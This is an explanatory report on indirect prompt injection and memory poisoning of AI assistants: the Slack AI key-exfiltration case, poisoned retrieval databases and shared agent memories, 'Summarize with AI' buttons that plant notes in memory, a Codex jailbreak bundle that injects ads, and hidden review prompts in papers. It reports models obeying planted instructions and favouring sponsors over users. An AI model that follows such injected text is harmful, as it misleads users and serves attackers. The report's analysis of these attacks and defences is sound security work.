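Red Hat, which supplies software and AI models to businesses, counts a flaw as a vulnerability only if it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the component. Its two highest ratings resemble Microsoft's. Flaws that let an attacker read or change other users' data are Critical if the attack needs no user interaction, and Important if it needs some. Red Hat calls harmful output an "AI safety" issue if the component is not affected in one of those three ways. But it gives a Low rating to poisoning through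 malicious fine-tuning that leads to wrong or malicious output, so it accepts that wrong answers can result from a security flaw, at least when someone has altered the model. Microsoft rated poisoning Critical in 2024, though the two companies were not rating quite the same thing. Red Hat rates models that it supplies to others, and can't know who will read their answers.

### Why changed output might be a content problem

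Google runs bounty programmes to get quick reports of security and abuse problems, and does not believe these programmes suit complaints about content. It prefers to receive such complaints through the feedback tools in its products, with details such as the model and the context.

A more basic reason for the distinction is that security staff can check whether a user's private data reached an attacker, and engineers can often close the route it took. To rate a misleading summary, staff would have to judge how misleading it was. Language models also write misleading summaries without any attacker, and may repeat a false claim from a web page that contains no instructions. The reader is equally misinformed in each case, so harm to the reader can't be what makes something a vulnerability.

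Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, adds that the severity of harmful output depends on where it appears. Hateful language in the marketing of a children's book does much more damage than the same words on a company's internal page, but CVSS can't express this difference well. Barlow proposes that each company rate such results by its own worst-case harms. A company using this method could rate a content problem, such as a false medical summary, above many data leaks. Intigriti, the bug bounty firm that published the article, sells help with such ratings, but the point about context holds regardless.

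### Why it might be a breach of integrity

The opposing view has a precedent at Microsoft. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in guidance for the company's AI engineers, described altering inputs to get a desired response as a breach of "model input integrity", even if the attacker gained no access or privileges. In one of their examples, an attack makes a filter classify harmless e-mails as spam. In another, trolls teach a system to ban certain words, and it then locks out legitimate users whose names match them. In both examples, an outsider changes how the system treats other people without stealing anything.

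Cross-site scripting is a useful comparison from ordinary web security. An attacker gets code into a page that other people open, and can use it to steal data or rewrite what they see. Google lists this among the common flaws that affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data. Because the attacker had no right to rewrite the page, Google's security staff don't have to decide whether the rewritten page is false before treating it as a flaw.

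The same approach would help with injection. Staff could run a request several times with the attacker's instruction and several times without it, leaving the rest of the document unchanged. A consistent difference would show that the instruction had changed the answer. Staff would not need to decide whether the answer was true, and an ordinary mistake by the model, or a false claim on a web page, would not count. They would still have to judge how large a difference matters.

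People rely on an answer as the product of the assistant they chose, and the operator has authorised the assistant to summarise an e-mail without authorising the sender to write the summary. An injected answer can therefore be seen as tampering, even though it has no earlier state to alter and the e-mail and the user's account are intact. Microsoft also expects its customers' security teams to deal with such cases. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes guidance from March 2026 that includes altered summaries and bias among the effects of indirect injection. This doesn't contradict the bug bar, since customers may need to watch for things that Microsoft can't patch, but it does make "content" seem a poor name for the problem.

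The 2023 rule seems better on balance than its successor. The term "content-related issue" covers both a user who coaxes offensive text out of a chatbot and a stranger who changes what a user reads. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible, and by that standard the first situation is often unimportant. The second is different because the stranger usually has no other way to write in the assistant's voice. Microsoft could give most such cases a low rating and reserve higher ones for answers that many people see or that affect important decisions. The drawback is that Microsoft would receive many reports about a weakness that, if David C is right, no one can fully repair.

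### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law comes closer to the integrity view, but only for AI systems classed as high-risk. Article 15(5), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting "system vulnerabilities". It applies even if no data is stolen. The related recital, on the same site, mentions attempts to alter a system's behaviour alongside attempts to compromise its "security properties", which suggests that legislators regarded altered behaviour as a cybersecurity problem in its own right.

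It is uncertain how much this demands in practice. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal challenges and shortcomings in the article, but concludes that its robustness and cybersecurity requirements demand resilience against disruptions of performance. Such a disruption occurs when a CV-screening tool recommends a candidate because of an instruction in the CV. The candidate may send a CV, but has no authority over the score. A provider might still argue that following instructions in a document is a general property of language models and not a "system vulnerability". Under that reading, the article would do little to protect the outputs of any system built on a language model.

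These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and education, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues. Reply bots and e-mail assistants are not normally high-risk systems, so even after those dates Article 15 will not settle whether a changed answer is a security flaw for most of them.

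## One entry in a shared database, many changed answers

Microsoft's 2023 rules gave a higher severity to injections that change what other users see. Such an attack takes little effort when an application searches the same database for all its users. The attacker writes one entry, and the application adds it to the model's input whenever a search for a user's question returns it.

### NVIDIA's book database

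NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* explains stored injection with an example application that answers questions about people's taste in books. Its database has a line for each person, listing titles they liked. When a user asks what Sonia Young enjoys, the application searches for lines close in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input as citations, and the model answers "Sherlock Holmes".

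The operator might fill such a database from a web form or by collecting existing reports. In the example, the attacker doesn't need to break in, because the form lets strangers add text. Instead of a title, the attacker uses the free-text field to enter an instruction for the model to disregard other evidence and name *The Divine Comedy* as everyone's favourite. When a user asks about Young, the search returns this line along with Young's real entry, and the model answers *The Divine Comedy*.

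Young's own entry is intact, and the model has it in its input when it gives the wrong answer. An administrator who checked that entry would find nothing wrong. The attacker's line can also change the answer about anyone else whenever the search returns that line.

NVIDIA explains how the attack reaches other users but doesn't report how often it succeeds. It recommends cleaning data before storing it, by limiting the length of entries, parsing them and converting them to another format. It also recommends checking periodically for unusual entries and restricting who can write to the database. Cleaning suits book titles well because the application could, for instance, match each title against a library catalogue and store only the catalogue number, which would leave no room for an instruction. It works poorly for help articles and chat messages, which are useful because of their free text.

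### Slack AI, August 2024

Slack AI answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace. It searches the user's private channels and every public channel, including those the user has never joined. The security firm PromptArmor found that a message in a public channel could therefore affect its answer to a colleague who had never seen the message.

In the main demonstration in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the attacker posted an instruction in a public channel with no other members. The victim had saved an API key, a secret code that gives software access to a service, in a private channel. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the assistant retrieved both messages and followed the attacker's instruction. The answer looked like an error message with a link to log in again. The link contained the key, and clicking it would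 have sent the key to the attacker.

In another demonstration, the victim asked about a colleague's messages and received an answer containing a phishing link. This demonstration didn't involve private data, and under Microsoft's current rules it might count only as influence on the output.

According to PromptArmor, Slack AI should cite every message that contributes to an answer. In the test with the key, it cited only the victim's private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In the phishing test, it did cite the attacker's channel, so users could not rely on the citations to trace the attack.

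PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024. Slack asked questions over the next two days and replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It pointed out that all members of a workspace can search and view public messages, and called this "intended behavior". That was true, but it did not address the complaint that one member's message could control Slack AI's answers to another. Willison (2024), in *20th August 2024*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem.

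PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) described a scenario in which someone with an account in the same workspace could phish users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances". It had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not explain what the patch changed.

Slack correctly said that the attack required several things to happen together. The attacker needed an account, the victim had to ask a question that brought up the message, and stealing the key also required a click. None of this would be unusual in a large company, though. Attackers may also no longer have needed an account after 14 August, when Slack AI began to read uploaded files. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that an outsider could then insert instructions through a document that an employee uploaded, but it had finished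 testing before the change.

### An entry has to be found before it can do anything

A stored instruction has no effect on a question that does not bring it up. Many applications search with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers, or vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The application does the same to the question and usually ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

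$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is a stored passage's vector. If the application gives the model the top five passages, the attacker's entry has to score higher than the fifth-best legitimate passage.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 100 questions for each of 11 public collections, which ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For every question, they added one malicious text and checked whether it reached the top five search results. Ordinary injected text never did in any collection. Text they had optimised for the search reached the top five almost every time in most collections, and cost as little as 21 cents per question.

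Competition from legitimate documents affected whether the attack succeeded, but the size of the collection made no observable difference. In one collection of 8.8 million passages, the fifth-best legitimate passage had an average similarity of 0.75 on questions where the attack succeeded, and as much as 0.82 where it failed. An attacker should therefore find it easier to target a question that the database answers badly than one that it answers well in several passages.

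Chang and colleagues next tested whether models followed the instruction in the text once it was in their input. The instruction was to give one fixed answer to every question. Across 11 models, a single text was often enough to produce that answer nearly every time. Larger models were no safer, and models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable, as expected from McHugh's account of the flaw.

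The results were different with an e-mail assistant built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The optimised e-mail reached the assistant in every run but changed the answer in at most 16% of them. An e-mail with a different instruction made the assistant send a phishing link in up to 84% of runs. So retrieval is necessary but may not be the main obstacle, and a high success rate for one kind of instruction is weak evidence that another kind will work.

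These tests favoured the attacker in one respect, because each text targeted a question known in advance. The question's exact wording mattered little, since rephrasing it reduced retrieval by less than ten percentage points in most collections. Knowing which embedding model the application used mattered more. In one pairing, text optimised for one model reached the top five only 10% of the time with another.

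The same dependence on the question appears with newer models. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested assistants based on models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1. In its tests, a separate memory system retrieved malicious memories for 90–95% of closely related questions but only 3–8% of distant ones.

### What survives reranking

Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search. Many real systems also divide documents into chunks and add a reranker, a slower model that reads the first results and reorders them. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) notes that rerankers give higher ranks to passages that directly answer the question, so they may drop a passage that scored well in the first search.

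In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), Yin, Wang and colleagues tested seven published attacks on a shopping assistant with all these stages except chunking. They used Amazon product data and 200 questions for each of two search methods. The search found ten products, a reranker kept the best five, and a language model recommended three. In the main test, the attacker altered the description of a product that normally ranked tenth, too low to reach the model that wrote the recommendations. The attack succeeded if that product was among the three recommended.

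The table averages the results over both search methods. In the middle column, the altered product is always among the ten search results, as earlier studies assumed. In the last column, it appears only if the search ranks it in the top ten.

| Kind of attack | Still found by the search | Recommended, place guaranteed | Recommended, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to override the task | 59% | 44% | 15% |
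| Text refined by another language model (three methods) | 92% | 54% | 47% |
| Computer-optimised strings of tokens (three methods) | 75% | 2% | 1% |

In the full system, the plain instruction's success rate fell by about two-thirds, mainly because adding the instruction made the description a worse match for the question. The refined text lost much less, and one refinement method did slightly better than before. The reranker was also a language model, so the injections could work on it, and adding it raised the average success rate by 16.5 percentage points when the search results were fixed. Passing on only the top five products reduced that increase by 4.6 points.

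Plain injected text survived the search 59% of the time here but never in the tests by Chang and colleagues. This is probably because Yin and colleagues added it to product descriptions that the search already found, while Chang and colleagues added a new document that had to compete on its own. An attacker who can edit a popular page therefore has a much easier task than one who can only add a new page.

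The study covers one kind of search and one model family, and the researchers chose the model partly because it was highly vulnerable. Real shops also rank products by reviews and sales, which are harder to fake, so the rates there may be lower.

### Memories shared between users

Some AI agents save notes on completed tasks and look them up later. If the memory belongs to one person, as with the assistants that "Summarize with AI" buttons try to influence, a bad note affects only that person's answers. But a company may give all its staff one agent with a shared memory. Sharing is useful because users often have related tasks, and an agent with separate memories can't use what it learned from one user to help another, as Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. In their tests, sharing helped most when a user had little relevant experience stored,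 but it also caused interference between users with different preferences.

A shared entry can lead to wrong answers even without an attacker. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells a hospital's database agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange, and a colleague who later asks how many patients there were last year, meaning the calendar year, gets the count for the past 12 months. In another case, a user agreed with an agent that a workspace's general channel was only for official announcements. When someone else asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, it used a smaller channel instead.

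Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it, and paired them with up to three related tasks from other users. The agent ran on GPT-4o and could do every task correctly without the stored convention. When the convention was stored, the results changed in 57% of runs in a simulated Slack workspace and in 60% and 71% with two hospital databases. These rates would be much lower in ordinary use, because the researchers picked conventions and tasks that would conflict. But the errors were hard to notice. With one of the hospital databases, 98% of failures were confident wrong answers. With the other, the agent gave no answer in 41% of failures, so the user could at least tell that something was wrong.

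These cases are not attacks, because nobody meant to influence anyone else's answers, but the mechanism is almost the same as in stored injection.

An attacker can use the same route on purpose. In an attack called MINJA, a user with no special access to the agent's memory asks questions that lead the agent to save misleading notes there. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, cites a 98.2% success rate for getting such notes into memory.

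Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that MINJA succeeded much less often when an agent's memory already held legitimate entries. They tried to make a hospital agent return one patient's data when staff asked about another. With an otherwise empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o mini. When the agent started with six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the rate fell below 7%. On a small Llama model, it fell from 53% to zero.

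On GPT-4o mini, much of the fall came from retrieval, because legitimate entries displaced malicious ones. On Llama, the malicious entries were still retrieved almost every time, so the correct examples seem to have outweighed them in the model's input. The test used only one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attack, but it suggests that a hospital's new patients would be the easiest targets, because the memory has no correct entries about them yet.

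*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving memories eagerly improves an agent's performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities, so designers who limit memory to reduce the risk may also reduce performance. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), leading agents remained vulnerable to text planted in one interaction and triggered in a later one, even when attacks within a single interaction seldom worked.

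### Deep-research agents and pages anyone can edit

A deep-research agent answers a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. The web is its shared database, and the agent's operator doesn't control who writes to it. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) asked three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users write the content.

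The same few pages kept coming up across searches, so running many searches offers less protection against a single bad page than one might expect. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that appeared for more than one question, and OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. An attacker who adds a comment to such a page does not need to know how anyone will word a question.

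The researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business, without posting anything on the real web. They added the text only if the agent had found the chosen page by itself. Co-STORM found the page in 60.6% of runs, and its report named the invented product or business in 50.6% of those, or about 31% of all runs (0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.31). The overall figures were 37% for STORM and 22% for OmniThink.

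In another test, the researchers added a longer passage to the end of full Reddit threads. The passage made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved, yet 18–31% of the reports named the invention.

How often the injected text affected reports depended heavily on its topic. Once an agent had retrieved the page, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in 0–30%. The researchers suspect that the model is less likely to accept claims about an unknown cryptocurrency.

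After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements said they were already facing such attempts, and changed their moderation. Zhang and colleagues then asked Co-STORM 460 questions about supplements. The planted text reached the agent in 99 cases, and 46 reports (10%) named a compound that does not exist.

It is unclear how well this would work on commercial products. The researchers could not intercept these products' searches, so a test would have required posting false claims publicly. They could only count how often the products cited user-written content, which made up 12% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% from OpenAI's product. OpenAI's agent may still read such pages without citing them.

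The planted sentences were false recommendations rather than commands, so most of these cases are misinformation, not command injection in the strict sense. But the route and the result for the reader are the same as for injection. Blocking user-written sites stopped the attack and lowered Co-STORM's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score measures what is lost, such as first-hand experience that official pages don't contain.

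### Screening when text is stored or when it is looked up

Suppose people ask an application 10,000 questions and its database contains one malicious entry. The search retrieves the entry for 2% of the questions, or 200, and the model follows its instructions in 30% of those, so 60 answers change. A check that stops 90% of these changes would still let 6 through.

How those 6 changed answers are distributed depends on when the check runs and what it reads. If it runs once, before the entry is stored, it either catches the entry and no answers change, or misses it and all 60 do. The 6 is then an average over many attacks. A check at lookup runs 200 times, but if it reads only the entry, it will probably give the same result every time. To stop about 54 of the 60, it would also have to read something that varies between lookups, such as the user's question or the other passages retrieved with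 the entry.

Screening entries when they are stored usually requires far fewer checks than screening them at each lookup. If the invented database has 2,000 entries and the application retrieves five passages for each of 10,000 questions, a storage check runs 2,000 times and a lookup check runs 50,000 times. For the deep-research agents, Zhang and colleagues estimated that having a language model examine every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33–61%, or by 7–11% if it examined only user-written pages.

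False alarms are also easier to handle at storage. With a false positive rate of 1%, the storage check would wrongly flag about 20 of the 2,000 entries, which a person could review in an afternoon. The lookup check would wrongly flag about 500 passages, each while a user was waiting for an answer. In both cases nearly all the alarms would be false, because only one entry is malicious. Yin and colleagues trained a detector on examples of the seven attacks and found, less drastically, that a larger share of its alarms were false when malicious documents were rarer. The share was about 3% when half the documents were malicious and about 29% when one in ten was. The three ready-made detectors they tried all missed the two most successful attacks.

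A storage check runs only once on each entry, and whatever it misses stays in the database. Yang and colleagues had a language model remove personal conventions from each exchange before the agent saved it. This reduced the share of changed results from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, where the memory consisted of conversation. The share fell only from 71% to 33% in one hospital database and from 60% to 41% in the other. There the agent also saved the program code it had written for each question, and that code still applied the convention after the model had deleted the sentence describing it.

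A check at lookup can catch entries that were stored before the operator introduced screening, or edited since, and it gets better whenever the detector does. For the open web it is the only choice, because the operator of a research agent can't inspect a Reddit comment before Reddit publishes it. Sunil and colleagues tried screening at both storage and lookup, with a score for how far the agent should trust each memory. They had difficulty setting the threshold, because a strict one could block every entry and a loose one missed subtle attacks.

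A lookup can also apply rules that do not depend on recognising an attack. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes private information reaching the wrong person because a search of pooled memory returned another user's entries. Filtering entries by owner would prevent that and stop one user's instructions from reaching another, but it would also end the sharing. As a compromise, the system Hu and colleagues built shares notes on how to do a task but takes preferences from the current user's own memory. This should help with cases like "last year", although a malicious task note could presumably still spread.

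Yang and colleagues suggest labelling each stored item with the user and task it came from. If the application also logged which items went into each answer, an operator who found a malicious entry could delete it and warn the people who received the altered answers.

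## "Summarize with AI" buttons that write to an assistant's memory

A company can also change the answers a person later receives without using a shared database, by adding an entry to the memory that an assistant keeps for that person alone. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to do this through website buttons with labels like "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opened the visitor's assistant, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, with a prefilled request to summarise the page. The requests Microsoft collected also included an instruction to remember something in the company's favour, usually that it was a trusted source. Microsoft called the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

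The button is a link whose web address includes text for an assistant's message box. Most major assistants accept such links and receive the text as if the user had typed it. The company writes the instruction, and the visitor, who is the affected user, unknowingly delivers it by clicking, so this falls between direct and indirect injection.

### How one click affects later answers

A language model retains nothing between conversations, so the assistant's software provides a memory by saving short notes and adding them to the model's input later. According to Microsoft, these notes can include a user's preferred writing style, details of past projects, and standing instructions, such as to always answer formally.

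Suppose someone clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog about freelancing. The assistant summarises the article and, if it follows the rest of the button's request, saves a note that the blog's owner is an authority on business software. Weeks later, the user asks which invoicing tool to buy. The software adds the note to the model's input, and the model may treat it as the user's own preference.

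How many answers the note affects depends on how the assistant selects notes. If it adds every note to every conversation, the note can affect answers even to unrelated questions. If it searches for relevant notes, it will seldom retrieve this one for unrelated questions, as in the tests on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1. But a note that recommends a site for "finance" is relevant to questions about mortgages, pensions and savings, whatever the original article was about.

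A saved instruction may also have more influence than the same instruction on a web page. According to *Bad Memory* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, Gadgil and colleagues at the University of Washington found in July 2026 that attacks worked when the text was already in an agent's memory files but failed when it was injected from outside. This is probably because developers train models to distrust retrieved pages, while a memory looks like something the user wanted to keep.

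Hovering over the button shows the full address, including the request, and the assistant's settings may list the new note. But the later answer may not mention the note, and few people would connect a software recommendation with an article they had summarised weeks before. Microsoft says that even suspicious users wouldn't know how to check, which seems exaggerated, since it explains in its own report where to look in Copilot.

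Whether a user can stop the request depends on the assistant. If the link only fills in the message box, the user can delete the unwanted part before sending. In 2025 the security firm Tenable found that ChatGPT submitted text from these links immediately, without asking for confirmation. Tenable rated the flaw high severity in *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*.

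### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic during a 60-day period. They found 50 distinct prompts intended to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes ("over 50" in the report's summary). The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites.

Most of the published examples are instructions for the assistant to treat a company as an authority on its subject, such as event planning or cryptocurrency. The most aggressive ones put whole passages of marketing copy into memory, with a list of product features. One prompt promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known website, and another came from a security vendor.

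The figures count different wordings, so they don't show how many people received each prompt or clicked on it. The search would also have missed buttons that appeared only on websites and never in an e-mail, so 31 is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how many companies do this. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) says over 50 companies were involved, apparently confusing companies with prompts.

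Companies did not need any technical skill. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a code package called CiteMET and a link generator on the website of Metehan Yesilyurt, a marketer. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt (2025) had presented the CiteMET method as a response to falling traffic from Google and called it "SEO for AI memory". Yesilyurt also suggested that online shops distribute such links just before Black Friday, so that customers' assistants would already remember the brand when asked what to buy.

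### Whether recommendations changed

Microsoft's report documents attempts to write to assistants' memory. In a demonstration with an invented website, the assistant's memory then listed the site as a trusted source, but the report doesn't measure whether later recommendations changed. Microsoft says only that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It gives hypothetical examples of harm, such as a business owner who invests the company's reserves in cryptocurrency on the advice of an assistant whose memory was manipulated.

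The missing figures matter a great deal because Microsoft's data are compatible with very different numbers of changed answers. If 1,000 people click a button, the assistant saves the note for 40% of them, each of those users later asks three relevant questions, and the note changes one answer in ten, then 1,000 × 0.4 × 3 × 0.1 = 120 answers change. If the assistant saves the note for 1% of them instead, only 3 answers change.

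Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, reports in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* that visits from ChatGPT to one recipe site rose from 232 to 1,835 between two five-month periods a year apart. In between, the site had added AI buttons, but it had also added written summaries to some pages. Markee believes the summaries were mainly responsible for attracting visitors from search engines. The figures can't show whether anyone came because the site was saved in an assistant's memory.

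The trade publication Search Engine Journal examined the buttons before Microsoft's report and tested a ChatGPT account whose memory did not contain the promoted domain. The domain did not appear as a source. This was one informal test, but the result fits how memory works and suggests that any effect is limited to people who click.

Indirect evidence suggests that a model will put a company's interests before the user's if told to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in situations where the company deploying them would gain from a sponsored recommendation. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. GPT 5.1 disrupted a purchase by bringing up sponsored options in 94% of cases. A note in memory has less authority than the operator's instructions, so these rates are probably a poor guide to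 how often a planted note would work. But they are a reason not to assume that a model would ignore such a note because it works against the user.

### Defences in Copilot and other assistants

Microsoft says it protects Copilot by filtering known injection patterns, separating the user's instructions from outside content, letting users see and control stored memories, and monitoring for new attacks. It also says that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

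Separating the user's instructions from outside content seems the least useful of these defences against the buttons, because the company's text arrives as the user's own message. An assistant could instead ask the user to confirm before it saves anything from a request that a link filled in. It would not need to recognise a malicious instruction to do this, although some users would presumably confirm without reading.

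Copilot users can delete individual memories or turn the feature off. Microsoft also advises people to check links before clicking, clear their assistant's memory from time to time, and ask the assistant to justify a suspicious recommendation. The last suggestion is weak because the assistant's reasons may be made up, as Grok's may have been.

Microsoft published searches that companies can use to find links to AI assistants in e-mail and Teams messages when the link's text contains words like "remember" or "citation". A match may be harmless, and shows only that someone received the link. Another search finds clicks, but none of the searches shows whether the assistant saved anything.

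In 2024, soon after ChatGPT gained a memory that was on by default, *ChatGPT*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, warned that an attacker could make the assistant remember false information, bias or instructions. OpenAI called planted memories a "model safety issue" and not a security issue, according to the blog's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*. Microsoft made a similar distinction in its own severity rules that year.

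The links targeted assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI, but none of the four companies appears to have responded publicly to Microsoft's findings. OpenAI now describes general defences against injection, such as model training and automatic scanning.

Google's definition of spam now includes a related practice, "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026) dates the change to 15 May and describes it as a clarification of existing rules. Google may take action against offending sites, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The policy could cover buttons that open Google's own AI Mode, which Yesilyurt's method also used, but it doesn't protect the memory of someone's ChatGPT account.

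### Attack or marketing

All the companies Microsoft found were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. The security writer Bruce Schneier considers the practice a form of optimisation for language models, similar to search engine optimisation (SEO), which aims to make a website rank higher in search results. Schneier (2026) predicts in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* that it is "going to be big business". SEO ranges from writing clear headings to deception. Microsoft compares the buttons with the deceptive end, known as SEO poisoning, and with adware, software that keeps showing people unwanted advertisements.

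Markee gives the fullest defence of the buttons. On the recipe site, visitors used them 5,416 times to ask about ingredient substitutions and 745 times to get a summary, so they are useful for something besides promotion. A saved note affects one person's assistant, not everyone's results as a search trick does. Markee agrees that hidden instructions are deceptive, but thinks a visible request that the user chooses to send is closer to a bookmark.

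However, Markee and Microsoft seem to be arguing about the same buttons. Markee's example of good practice is a request to summarise a cod recipe and associate the blog with expertise in such recipes in future. Apart from the subject, this is nearly identical to a health company's prompt that Microsoft lists as poisoning. Markee calls this kind of request transparent because users can read and edit it, while Microsoft calls it hidden because it sits behind a button that offers a summary.

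Microsoft has the better argument when the button's label mentions only a summary, especially if the assistant runs the request immediately. Search Engine Journal, which has no general objection to SEO, had already complained that users can't tell from such a link that it will write to their ChatGPT memory. Some blogs instead label the button "Remember this site", which avoids most of this problem.

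A planted note also differs from a bookmark, which records only that the user saved a page. The note records the company's opinion of itself as though the user shared it. This matters little for a cod recipe but more for health and financial advice, which several of the prompts targeted.

The buttons have a more limited reach than SEO because a company needs a separate click from each person it wants to influence. But a planted memory is visible only in the user's own account, and no search company can remove it. With SEO, competitors can notice manipulation because search rankings are public, and Google can demote the site for everyone.

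When a user asks for a summary and a company uses the request to tell the user's assistant whom to trust, the company is giving an instruction it has no authority to give. The companies are legitimate, but that doesn't settle whether this is command injection, since the employer who hid an instruction in a job advertisement was legitimate too.

### Advertisements in a coding agent's instructions

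*Prompt Adware*, published by the security firm Check Point in November 2026, describes a case in which the advertisements did appear, and uses it to warn businesses about hidden changes to AI agents' instructions. The case involves Haiou, a free bundle of files that people install to jailbreak Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Haiou tries to remove Codex's restrictions, but it also edits the file of standing instructions that Codex reads in every session. Codex then answers an ordinary greeting with an advertisement for a service that passes requests on to AI models.

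Haiou's author probably gives the bundle away to find customers for the paid service, according to a Check Point technical report quoted in The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026). Haiou had been on the code-sharing site GitHub since July and had 403 stars, which are roughly like bookmarks, but the number of installations is unknown. A separate program for configuring Codex also included the bundle.

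The people who saw the advertisements had installed Haiou themselves to change how Codex behaved, so they are less sympathetic victims than someone who clicked a summary button. But they had asked for fewer restrictions, not advertising. By Willison's test, this is tampering with trusted text rather than injection, like the edit to Grok's system prompt in May 2025.

ChatGPT has also carried its own advertisements since February 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) describes how users can avoid them by paying or by accepting fewer free messages. Haiou's users did not have that choice, and OpenAI did not approve the advertisement.

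An advertisement in reply to "hello" is easy to notice, but Drimel (2026) points out in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* that the same method could quietly bias an agent's technical advice. Check Point found no sign that Haiou stole data or that the advertised service was malicious. Haiou's developer had also experimented with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but in Check Point's test Claude Code recognised the injected instruction and refused to follow it.

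## Hidden instructions in papers sent for peer review

In peer review, a journal or conference asks researchers to judge a paper before it decides whether to publish it. Some reviewers upload the paper to a chatbot and ask for a review, and the model then reads any instruction the author has hidden in the file. The reviewer passes along the author's instruction, just as a visitor who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button passes a company's instruction to their own assistant. This affects the reviewer, the organisers who rely on the review, and researchers with competing papers.

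### Eighteen papers on arXiv

At the start of July 2025, Nikkei Asia journalists Shogo Sugiyama and Ryosuke Eguchi reported finding hidden instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the instructions asked AI tools for positive reviews and were written in text that human readers could not see. The papers came from 14 universities in eight countries, according to a Japan Times article quoted by Price (2025) in *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity*. Most of the papers were in computer science.

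Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, repeated the search on 7 July and found 18 papers. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2026) sorts them by the instructions they contained. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the model to follow for the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the hidden texts were nearly identical, so Lin suspects that authors copied them from each other, as the job bot's attackers seem to have done with their opening phrase.

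Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers or in published papers. But the count of 18 is a minimum, because the search could find only phrases that Lin expected, in papers whose public version still contained them. An author needs the instruction only in the copy sent to reviewers, which many conferences keep confidential, and can delete it before posting the paper elsewhere.

### The authors' defence

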